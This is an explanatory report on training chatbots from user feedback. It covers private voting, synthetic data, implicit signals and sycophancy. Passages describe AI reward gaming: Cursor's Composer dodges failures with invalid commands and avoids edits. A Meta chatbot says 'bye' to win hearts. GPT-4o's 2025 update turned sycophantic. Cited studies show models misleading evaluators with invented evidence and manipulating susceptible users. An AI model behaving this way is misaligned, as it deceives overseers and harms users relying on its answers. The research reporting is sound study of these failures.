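If 5,500 of 10,000 users' reports are positive, q is 0.55 and the estimated true share is 60%. The standard error, the typical random error in this estimate, is √(q(1 − q)/10,000) / 0.5, or about one percentage point. It would be half a point without the coin flips, so the developer needs about four times as many users to get the same precision with them. A popular feature has enough users for this. For an answer about warfarin that only 100 people rated, the standard error is ten points, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

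The same correction works for training a reward model. The developer replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with 0.25 + 0.5σ(r(A) − r(B)), the probability that a phone reports a preference for answer A. A preference that 73% of users share appears in only 61.5% of reports, so detecting it takes more comparisons.

Frequent voters are harder to protect. If Maria votes ten times and ε = ln 3 has to cover all ten votes, each vote gets a tenth of that ε, and her phone can send her true vote only 52.7% of the time. With 10,000 votes from 1,000 such users, the standard error rises to about nine points. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also finds that randomised response is much less accurate when each user votes many times. Hiding individual votes also makes it harder to find users who vote dishonestly.

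A larger problem is that the coin flips protect only the vote. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that much of the research on private feedback treats the prompt and answers as public. Maria probably cares far less about who sees her thumbs-down than about who sees her message explaining why her husband is hiding his methadone. If the developer stores the whole conversation with each vote, as Anthropic does, randomising the vote does not protect that message.

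### Grading artificial conversations

Differential privacy can protect the text as well. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes replacing users' prompts with artificial ones. The developer starts with a language model trained on public text and trains it further on real prompts. Each training step limits how far any one prompt can change the model and adds random noise to the total change. The finished model then writes many new prompts.

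The artificial prompts may over-represent some topics, so the developer sorts the real and artificial prompts into the same groups. It adds noise to the number of real prompts in each group and selects artificial prompts to match those noisy counts. Both stages use up some of the privacy limit, so the developer's reported ε has to cover both.

A doctor can then grade the model's answers to the artificial prompts, discuss them with colleagues or publish them. None of this weakens the guarantee, because nothing people do with a differentially private result can reveal more about the original data than the result itself does. Artificial text from a model trained without the noise lacks this protection, because the model could memorise the words of Maria's prompt and reproduce them.

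If the limit covers everything Maria wrote and Daniel's secret appears only in her conversations, the limit also protects him. Redaction can't guarantee him this protection. But the guarantee protects Maria and Daniel only from people who see the artificial prompts or the model that generated them. The developer still holds the original conversations, which authorised staff could read and a thief could steal.

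Noise strong enough to hide one person's conversation will usually also hide a mistake that appears in only five conversations. The artificial collection may therefore contain plenty of questions about warfarin and ibuprofen, which a doctor could have written anyway, but not the unusual conversation that the developer most needed to see. The 2024 method also generates instructions rather than whole conversations, so it wouldn't reproduce the way Maria's mention of her clot gets lost among her holiday plans.

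*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) applies the idea to the judgments. The method learns people's preferences from private comparisons under differential privacy, then creates artificial comparisons for public prompts. A hospital whose doctors have already compared answers to confidential questions could use it to share what the doctors preferred without releasing the questions, although public prompts may not cover the cases that made the doctors' judgments valuable.

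### Keeping the text on the user's device

The developer can also avoid collecting the text by using federated learning. The developer sends a copy of a model to many users' phones, and each phone trains its copy on local data and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The developer averages these changes to update the central model, then repeats the process. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) applies this method to human feedback. In a simple version, Maria's phone would train a small reward model on the answers she preferred, and the developer would combine it with reward models from thousands of other phones.

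The changes to a model can reveal some of the text that produced them. A developer can reduce this risk with encryption that lets its server see only the sum of the changes from many phones, and with random noise that makes the sum differentially private. Without such measures, keeping the text on the phone gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and may protect Maria less than a well-made collection of artificial text would.

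Google has trained the word suggestions on its phone keyboard this way for years, but a keyboard model is tiny compared with a chatbot. Most chatbots are too large to run on a phone, so Maria's message has to reach the developer's servers for her to get an answer. Federated training would keep her votes on the phone, but the conversation would already have left it. Pham and colleagues list methods that hide a prompt even from the company running the model, including calculations on encrypted text and sealed hardware, but describe them as too expensive for normal use or restricted to certain models and providers.

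Even when the text does stay on the phone, no expert can read it, so the developer has to rely on users' own judgments, which it receives only as an average. If most users preferred the friendly answer that called ibuprofen harmless, the central model would learn to prefer it too, and the developer could not ask a doctor to check the conversations.

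## Collecting feedback from users during ordinary use

A developer that relies on users' judgments must get them from people who are using the product for something else. Explicit feedback is a judgment a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a judgment the developer infers from what the user does, such as rephrasing a question or deleting suggested code. Users give implicit feedback constantly and explicit feedback rarely, but much of the implicit feedback is ambiguous.

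### Votes and choices

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows that an answer pleased or annoyed someone enough to make them click. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an AI chat tool in their code editor. Over nine weeks, the developers voted on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Consumers may click even less. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 conversations with a Tencent assistant, or one per 615. These users had volunteered to share their logs, so they were probably more engaged than most.

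Users who vote on answers are not typical of all users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes them as mostly people who are delighted or, far more often, annoyed. Suppose 80% of 100,000 users are satisfied with an answer. If 0.3% of the satisfied users and 3% of the dissatisfied ones vote, the developer receives 240 upvotes and 600 downvotes, so only 29% of the votes are positive.

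In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, the raw average missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method missed by only 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough estimates of how often upvotes arrive and how heavily downvotes outweigh them. They argue that a developer can estimate both from its own vote counts. But 240 upvotes and 600 downvotes could mean either that dissatisfied users vote more often or that everyone votes equally often and only 29% of users are satisfied. A developer could find out which is true by surveying a random sample of users, including people who never vote.

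Some chatbots occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. The topic and the user's mood affect the user's opinion of both answers equally. Because the developer decides when to ask, the sample depends less on which users feel strongly, although users can ignore the request or click at random to get past it. There are few published figures on how often users respond. Generating a second answer also takes more computing time and makes the user more likely to see a wrong answer, such as one that calls ibuprofen harmless.

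### What users do next

Many users correct a chatbot in their next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of messages as repeated requests with added feedback, such as a correction or clarification. Another 4.8% repeated the request without feedback, and only 1.25% praised the answer. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were repeated requests with feedback, so long conversations supply a large share of this feedback.

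Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports feedback in the second message of 30 of 34 hand-labelled WildChat conversations. A user who asks for a label on a chart's axis may be criticising the chart or making the next request. The distinction is also hard to automate. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations in the same study, it found 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms.

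Repeating or rephrasing a question shows that the user wanted a different answer, but not why. Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeats and 4,773 rephrasings in their 40,000 conversations, compared with 199 explicit complaints. A user might repeat a request because the answer was wrong, because the connection failed or because they wanted another version, such as a second poem. Complaints are clearer, but the developer may learn nothing more from the conversation after one. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of conversations ended as soon as the assistant replied poorly to the complaint.

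A message's tone can also show what the user thinks of a response. Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate the tone of the Google developers' messages. The model detected clear sentiment in about 8% of interactions, 13 times as many as received a vote, and most of it was negative. People agreed with 85% of the negative labels they checked and 69% of the positive ones. Developers who sent more negative messages were slightly less likely to use the tool again the following month.

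Accepting suggested code is a quick judgment that it looks right, and everyone who uses the tool makes such judgments. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a code editor whose model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their training, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average:

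0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes imply about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users benefited mainly from fewer interruptions.

When users edit a model's output, their edits show what they needed instead. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected such edits at Tencent Cloud, where more than 10,000 people a day each made an average of 273 requests for code. Their software records the text on either side of the gap that the model tried to fill. Once the programmer moves on, the software treats whatever now fills the gap as the correct answer, and another model trims that answer to a suitable length. Over five months of training on these answers,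 the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. These are monthly figures, so changes in what people were working on may explain part of the rise. Dong and colleagues also warn that programmers sometimes leave a temporary workaround in place.

A purchase shows that a recommendation was good enough to pay for, but only buyers provide this signal. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logs from JD.com's shopping assistant. They kept 7,001 conversations that ended in a purchase, so their data doesn't show how often shoppers buy. After training on purchases and then on follow-up messages, the model ranked the purchased product first in 42% of test conversations, up from 27%. The test used past logs, in which shoppers had chosen among products the old assistant showed them, so a live trial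 could turn out differently.

### Training on reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages get a heart, mostly in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. The team chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week.

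The researchers first trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. Hearts are so rare that the team raised their share of the training data to 10%. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although many users who like a message never react to it. The reward model therefore learned what prompts people to send hearts, which is only loosely related to the quality of an answer.

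The model predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues had it score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions.

The team then trained Llama 3 with three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They varied only the weight on hearts and tested three versions on at least a million live prompts each.

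| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain at the lower weight is uncertain, because the margin of error runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. Safety scores fell in both trained versions.

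At the higher weight, the chatbot started ending conversations for no reason. Users often send a heart as they say goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the model learned to say it more. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye repeatedly. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. That would be a serious problem in a medical conversation, where the chatbot may need to ask Maria what else she takes. The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, which seldom get a heart from users.

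Han and colleagues preferred the lower weight and suggested counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. In 2025, a related problem led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

### Training on follow-up messages

A correction contains far more information than a heart. Suppose the chatbot recommends ibuprofen and Maria replies, "But I told you I take warfarin." The main method of Jin and colleagues would use her reply as follows:

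1. A language model recognises the reply as feedback on the previous answer.
2. The chatbot rewrites that answer with Maria's reply in view.
3. A reward model checks that the rewrite is at least as good as the original, and a second filter removes low-quality examples.
4. A language model summarises Maria's past conversations in a short description, for example that she likes brief answers.
5. The chatbot trains on the pair with DPO, with the rewrite as the preferred answer.

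In the last step, the chatbot receives the description and the conversation up to Maria's question, but not her correction, so it learns to take the warfarin into account without a reminder. Keeping a description of each user also requires consent to store and combine that user's conversations.

Another method handles requests that drew no feedback. The chatbot generates 64 answers, and a reward model given the user's description picks the best and the worst for DPO. The user never judges these answers, so the choice is only a guess at what they would like.

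Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model compare new answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. Llama 3.1 8B won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 52.0% after training on answers rewritten using users' feedback, and 46.3% after training on answers rewritten without it. The users' corrections therefore added 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain, and the rest of the training process added 13.8.

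Filtering made a larger difference. In a separate comparison, training on rewrites raised the score by 23.4 points with the quality filters and by 2.5 points without them. Feedback from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten users.

The experiment may understate how useful corrections are for training. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training conversations with Llama's but kept the users' replies, so some replies corrected mistakes that Llama's answers didn't contain. A developer that trains on its own chatbot's conversations would not have this problem.

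### Learning from outcomes in a deployed coding assistant

The code editor company Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on what users do with the assistant's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond and turns the responses into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model. It then checks the new version on a set of coding tests and releases it if nothing important has become worse.

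The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback is about the version that Cursor is training. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model issued an invalid command, for instance when trying to read a file. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

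Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation because they need working code. But this need only protects them against faults they notice. A security hole can stay in the code for months, and the edit that introduced it counts as a success until someone finds the hole.

### Is feedback in ordinary dialogue too noisy?

Most conversations have no outcome as clear as working code, and researchers disagree about how much a developer can learn from what users say in them.

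Liu and colleagues called such feedback a noisy learning signal. They collected answers that users had complained about and used GPT-4o-mini to write two replacements for each, one taking the complaint into account and one based only on the original question. They then trained two small models on the replacements from two collections of conversations, for a total of four comparisons.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the models trained on the replacements written with the complaints visible scored higher in three of four comparisons and almost the same in the other. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, they scored lower in all four. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8.

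One explanation is that the training taught the models to guess what users want but haven't said. If someone asks for a summary and then wants more detail, a longer first answer would have suited them better. But a model that learns to write longer summaries for everyone will follow clear instructions less closely.

Praise was a problematic form of feedback in conversations from a site where people test chatbots. Users often praised a model for breaking its safety rules, apparently to encourage it to continue.

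In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation was at fault. They measured whether a rewritten answer fixed the specific problem described in the feedback. In one test, they planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts to delete every account. In another, they used real complaints.

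| Model and type of problem | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the rewrite with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI grader which rewrite was better. For Gemini's rewrites, the grader chose the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and in 34% of cases with real complaints. An evaluation that uses such a grader can therefore make useful feedback appear to have no benefit.

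The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. An AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its agreement with people's verdicts was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, the feedback on planted errors was always correct, while feedback from real users may be wrong.

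Hong and colleagues provide separate evidence that AI models miss what bothers users. They showed 26 models answers that users had reacted to well or badly. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model overall, identified 61.5% of the answers that users had reacted badly to, and DeepSeek V3 identified 11.6%. A model that the team trained on users' reactions identified 72.4%. This shows that users' reactions contain information the other models lacked, but it doesn't show that the users were right.

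The two findings about dialogue are compatible because they concern different effects. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a complaint usually helps to repair the answer it refers to, while Liu and colleagues found that training on thousands of such repairs sometimes worsens answers to other people's questions. Part of the drop on WildBench may have occurred because the grader, GPT-4, overlooked repairs. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench and favoured the feedback-trained models in most comparisons there.

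### When feedback helps and when it harms

Much feedback applies only to the person who gave it. For example, a cook who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a personal requirement, not correcting a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified 47.9% of them as reasons to change the answer for everyone who asks the same question.

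*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that separates the two kinds of comment before training. A language model splits each message into single points and compares each point with the original request. Suppose Maria writes, "I said I take warfarin. Keep it shorter, and suggest a film for tonight." Every correct answer must allow for the warfarin, so that point changes how the chatbot answers by default. A good answer could be long or short, so her request for a shorter one trains a separate component, which reads each finished answer and decides whether it needs adjusting. The chatbot learns nothing about its medical answer from the film request.

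The sorting uses the same underlying model that is learning from the feedback. If that model hasn't learned that warfarin matters, it may classify Maria's correction as a personal preference.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from feedback for weeks. A small model practised shopping tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

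The results were much worse when the judge had to interpret the reactions of simulated shoppers. Some shoppers thanked the model for trying after it failed to buy anything, and one version of the judge counted their thanks as approval. On the first night, three of the five models using that version trained on one to three of these failures. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

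Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of the five models trained with this judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached by models trained on the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after training on a single polite failure. By day 60, the other four had also declined badly, although their lessons had remained almost free of failures. Kongsilp suspects they had too few lessons.

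Clear feedback from users is of little use if they can't see what happened. In a customer service test, the simulated customers didn't know whether the model had changed their booking correctly. The judge interpreted their reactions accurately, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it.

These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and a large chatbot trained on millions of conversations would probably not collapse because of one bad example. But the customer service result doesn't depend on model size, because no judge can extract knowledge that the user never had. Maria can't check whether ibuprofen is safe for her the way a programmer can often check code by running it. If the chatbot tells her that it is safe and she replies, "Thanks, that's a relief," even a judge that interprets her reply correctly will record a success.

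### Volunteers, donated conversations and Arena

Developers without a popular product can use public collections of feedback. In 2023, more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated conversations for OpenAssistant, a project that published them for anyone to use. The volunteers wrote both the questions and the assistant's replies, so their ratings don't cover the mistakes current models make.

Other collections contain conversations that users agreed to share. WildChat gave users free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat logs. These users brought everyday tasks, though perhaps fewer private ones than they otherwise would have.

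On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site thus collects preference comparisons without paying graders. Liu and colleagues found that conversations from the site were shorter than WildChat's and included more odd or poorly defined tasks, because visitors come to test the models. Public voting also attracts people who want to rig the models' ranking.

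### Usable judgments per million conversations

Hong's counts give a rough estimate of how much feedback a chatbot developer could collect if all users allowed training on their conversations and behaved like Tencent's volunteers. The estimate leaves out the roughly 258,000 repeated questions, because a repeat doesn't reveal what was wrong.

| Stage | Dislike clicks | Rephrasings and complaints |
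|---|---|---|
| Signals in one million conversations | 1,625 | 124,300 |
| Software interprets them correctly (100% of clicks, 85% of messages) | 1,625 | 105,700 |
| The point applies to other users (47.9%) | 780 | 50,600 |
| The example passes a quality filter (50%) | 390 | 25,300 |

The 85% comes from Nam's check of negative messages, and the 47.9% comes from Don-Yehiya's sorting of complaints. The 50% is a guess. The developer can't tell which 780 clicks apply to other users because clicks come without explanations.

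The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Google's developers voted in 2% of conversations, which would produce 20,000 votes per million conversations instead of 1,625, though the 2% includes upvotes. One of Kongsilp's judges was more cautious and gave a verdict on only 30% of test reactions. Using that rate instead of 85% would leave about 9,000 usable messages. If only one user in five allowed training, the 25,300 usable messages would fall to about 5,000.

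No stage in the table checks whether the user was right. If 2% of the conversations were about medicine, about 500 of the 25,300 judgments would be medical. A doctor who spent half an hour on each could check them all in 250 hours, which would cost $9,250 at $37 an hour or $45,000 at $180, before the vendor's margin. But the doctor would see only cases in which the user had objected, and a user who believes a dangerous answer has no reason to object.

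## Checking whether users can judge the answers

Suppose Maria, who takes warfarin, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a splitting headache. She can judge better than a doctor whether the chatbot understood her question, whether its tone suited someone in pain and, by the next morning, whether the headache has gone. But she doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and a thumbs-up combines all of these in one rating.

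In other subjects too, users can often judge whether an answer is clear but not whether it is correct. A tenant can say whether a chatbot clearly explained a break clause in a lease, but usually not whether a court would enforce the clause. A student can say that a proof was easy to follow, but it may have been easy because it skipped the hard step. Users also differ in what they can judge, and a pharmacist who asked Maria's question could probably check the answer. A developer that wants to treat votes as evidence of correctness therefore has to find out how well they match experts' judgments in each subject.

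### Patients and doctors on the same answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians checked the AI's answers, which the researchers sorted into high and low accuracy. Ninety-six members of the public each read ten questions, with one answer to each, and said whether the answer was valid, without knowing who had written it. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of advice. The answers did not differ significantly in length or reading difficulty, so a preference for longer or simpler text doesn't explain the result.

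GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the participants only imagined being the patient. Some of the low-accuracy answers were also doubtful rather than wrong, because an answer went into that group if three of the four physicians rated it "maybe".

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, made a similar comparison with much stronger models. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answered 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians' ratings differed between the models, whereas the laypeople rated all three favourably. But the physicians' criteria included accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored how trustworthy, clear and easy to act on the answers were. The laypeople may have been right that all three models wrote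 clearly, but their ratings contained little information about which one was medically better.

What judges are asked matters even when they are experts. For *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons between models' answers and also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B, the model they preferred most often, failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second from last in preference, failed in 6.8%. The models did not all face the same questions, so these figures can't show which is safer.

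The clinicians' individual choices are better evidence. Length, clarity and completeness explained their preferences slightly better than the accuracy and harmlessness scores did. A doctor asked "Which is better?" may therefore choose a clear, thorough answer despite a fault they would mark down if asked about safety. To correct for this, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a preference whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness, and recalculated the ranking. A developer can avoid the problem more cheaply by asking about safety from the start.

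### How users rate answers that agree with them

Users also have a reason to favour some wrong answers, because they like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the sycophantic version considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who had talked to the other version.

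Across the three experiments, people rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, so the answers they rated higher contradicted the consensus. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Their age, personality and familiarity with AI did not significantly change how much sycophancy raised their ratings, so a developer probably couldn't solve the problem by choosing its raters carefully.

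Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. All four were about equally accurate on neutral questions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

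In a separate test, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. The accuracy-first version also scored lower for respect and trust. The questions had no right answer, so these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers to right ones. The accuracy-first version may also have disagreed in a colder tone, and the study couldn't separate the effect of tone from that of disagreement. Cheng and colleagues separated the two in one experiment by writing both agreeing and disagreeing answers in a warm style and a machine-like style. Style had no significant effect on quality ratings, which suggests that agreement matters more than warmth.

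More flattery does not always earn higher ratings. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with people so often. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people's quality ratings rose as answers moved from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell for the two most sycophantic levels. Cheng and colleagues compared only endorsement with disapproval, so they couldn't have detected such a peak. Together, the studies suggest that people rate criticism down more reliably than they rate heavy flattery up. If so, training on their ratings would remove useful criticism first, and that loss is harder to notice than gushing praise.

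People who choose an agreeable chatbot may not be judging its advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These participants were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice reflected comfort, so a developer who treats it as a judgment of the advice is misreading it.

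### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed this behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

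According to the fuller account, OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

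A small change in the weights can be enough to favor a flattering answer over an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on the votes, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If votes count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.58. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.56. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own.

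OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automatic tests looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, real users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

The trial was a weak check on a model trained on votes, because it measured success partly by votes. OpenAI's other measures in such trials are how often users choose the model's answer over another and how much they use the product. Sycophancy can raise both. If training makes a model more pleasing to users but less accurate, a test of whether users are pleased will show an improvement.

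Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing ChatGPT's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give expert testers' impressions more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and base training more on long-term satisfaction.

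It is still unclear how much of the problem the votes caused. OpenAI says only that they "likely" amplified it, and neither account reports a training run that removed the votes and kept everything else the same. OpenAI's earlier use of votes is also unclear, because the first account describes them as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, while the second presents the vote-based reward as an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any training on thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

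### Two experiments from 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar failures in experiments. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards based on human approval. Human evaluators then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the evaluators more likely to approve an answer but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs. The models had learned to present selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

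Later work shows that the problem also affects evaluators who aren't rushed. The users who liked the GPT-4o update could take as long as they wanted to judge its answers. Elhassan's clinicians had professional training, but their preferences still followed presentation at least as closely as safety. More time and knowledge help only if evaluators use them to check the answer.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Some of these users rewarded harmful behaviour, such as encouragement to act on a destructive impulse. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so the manipulation would barely show up in an average over all users.

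The GPT-4o case does not confirm that such targeting happens in a real product. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. Nearly everyone in Cheng's experiments was open to the effect, which suggests that developers shouldn't look only for a vulnerable minority. The 2024 experiment is still a good reason to check how a model treats particular groups, especially if it stores information about its users.

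### Why more votes may not help

If users' mistakes were random, a developer could correct them by collecting more votes. Suppose 71 users independently choose between two answers, and each has a probability p of picking the better one. The majority is right when at least 36 of them are:

P(majority is right) = the sum, for k from 36 to 71, of C(71, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(71 − k)

Here C(71, k) is the number of ways to choose which k users are right. If each user is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 80% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 20% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the principle in 1785 that additional votes improve the result when individuals do better than chance and worsen it when they do worse.

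Small differences in users' accuracy greatly change how many votes are needed. If users are right 60% of the time, it takes 17 votes for the majority to be right 80% of the time. If they are right 51% of the time, it takes about 1,770.

The formula assumes that users are equally likely to be right about every question. But users could also average 55% by being right 65% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 25% of the time on the rest, where most people share a misconception.

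| Votes per question | Users are right 55% of the time on every question | Users are right 45% of the time on every question | Users average 55% but share a misconception on a quarter of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 71 | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 75% |

In the last column, no number of votes can raise the result above 75%. The developer also can't spot the errors by looking for disagreement, because large majorities of users agree on the questions they get wrong. For example, many people assume that a painkiller sold without a prescription must be harmless, and asking a thousand of them provides little more evidence than asking one.

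Shekar's figures give a real example. If half of the answers are good and half are poor, a person who accepts 95% of the good ones and 87% of the poor ones is right 54% of the time overall, but about only 13% of the poor answers. If these rates held for every good and every poor answer, a majority vote among 71 such people would accept nearly all the answers and be right 50% of the time, which is worse than one person alone. Having people compare two answers would stop them from accepting both, but it wouldn't correct a belief that most of them share.

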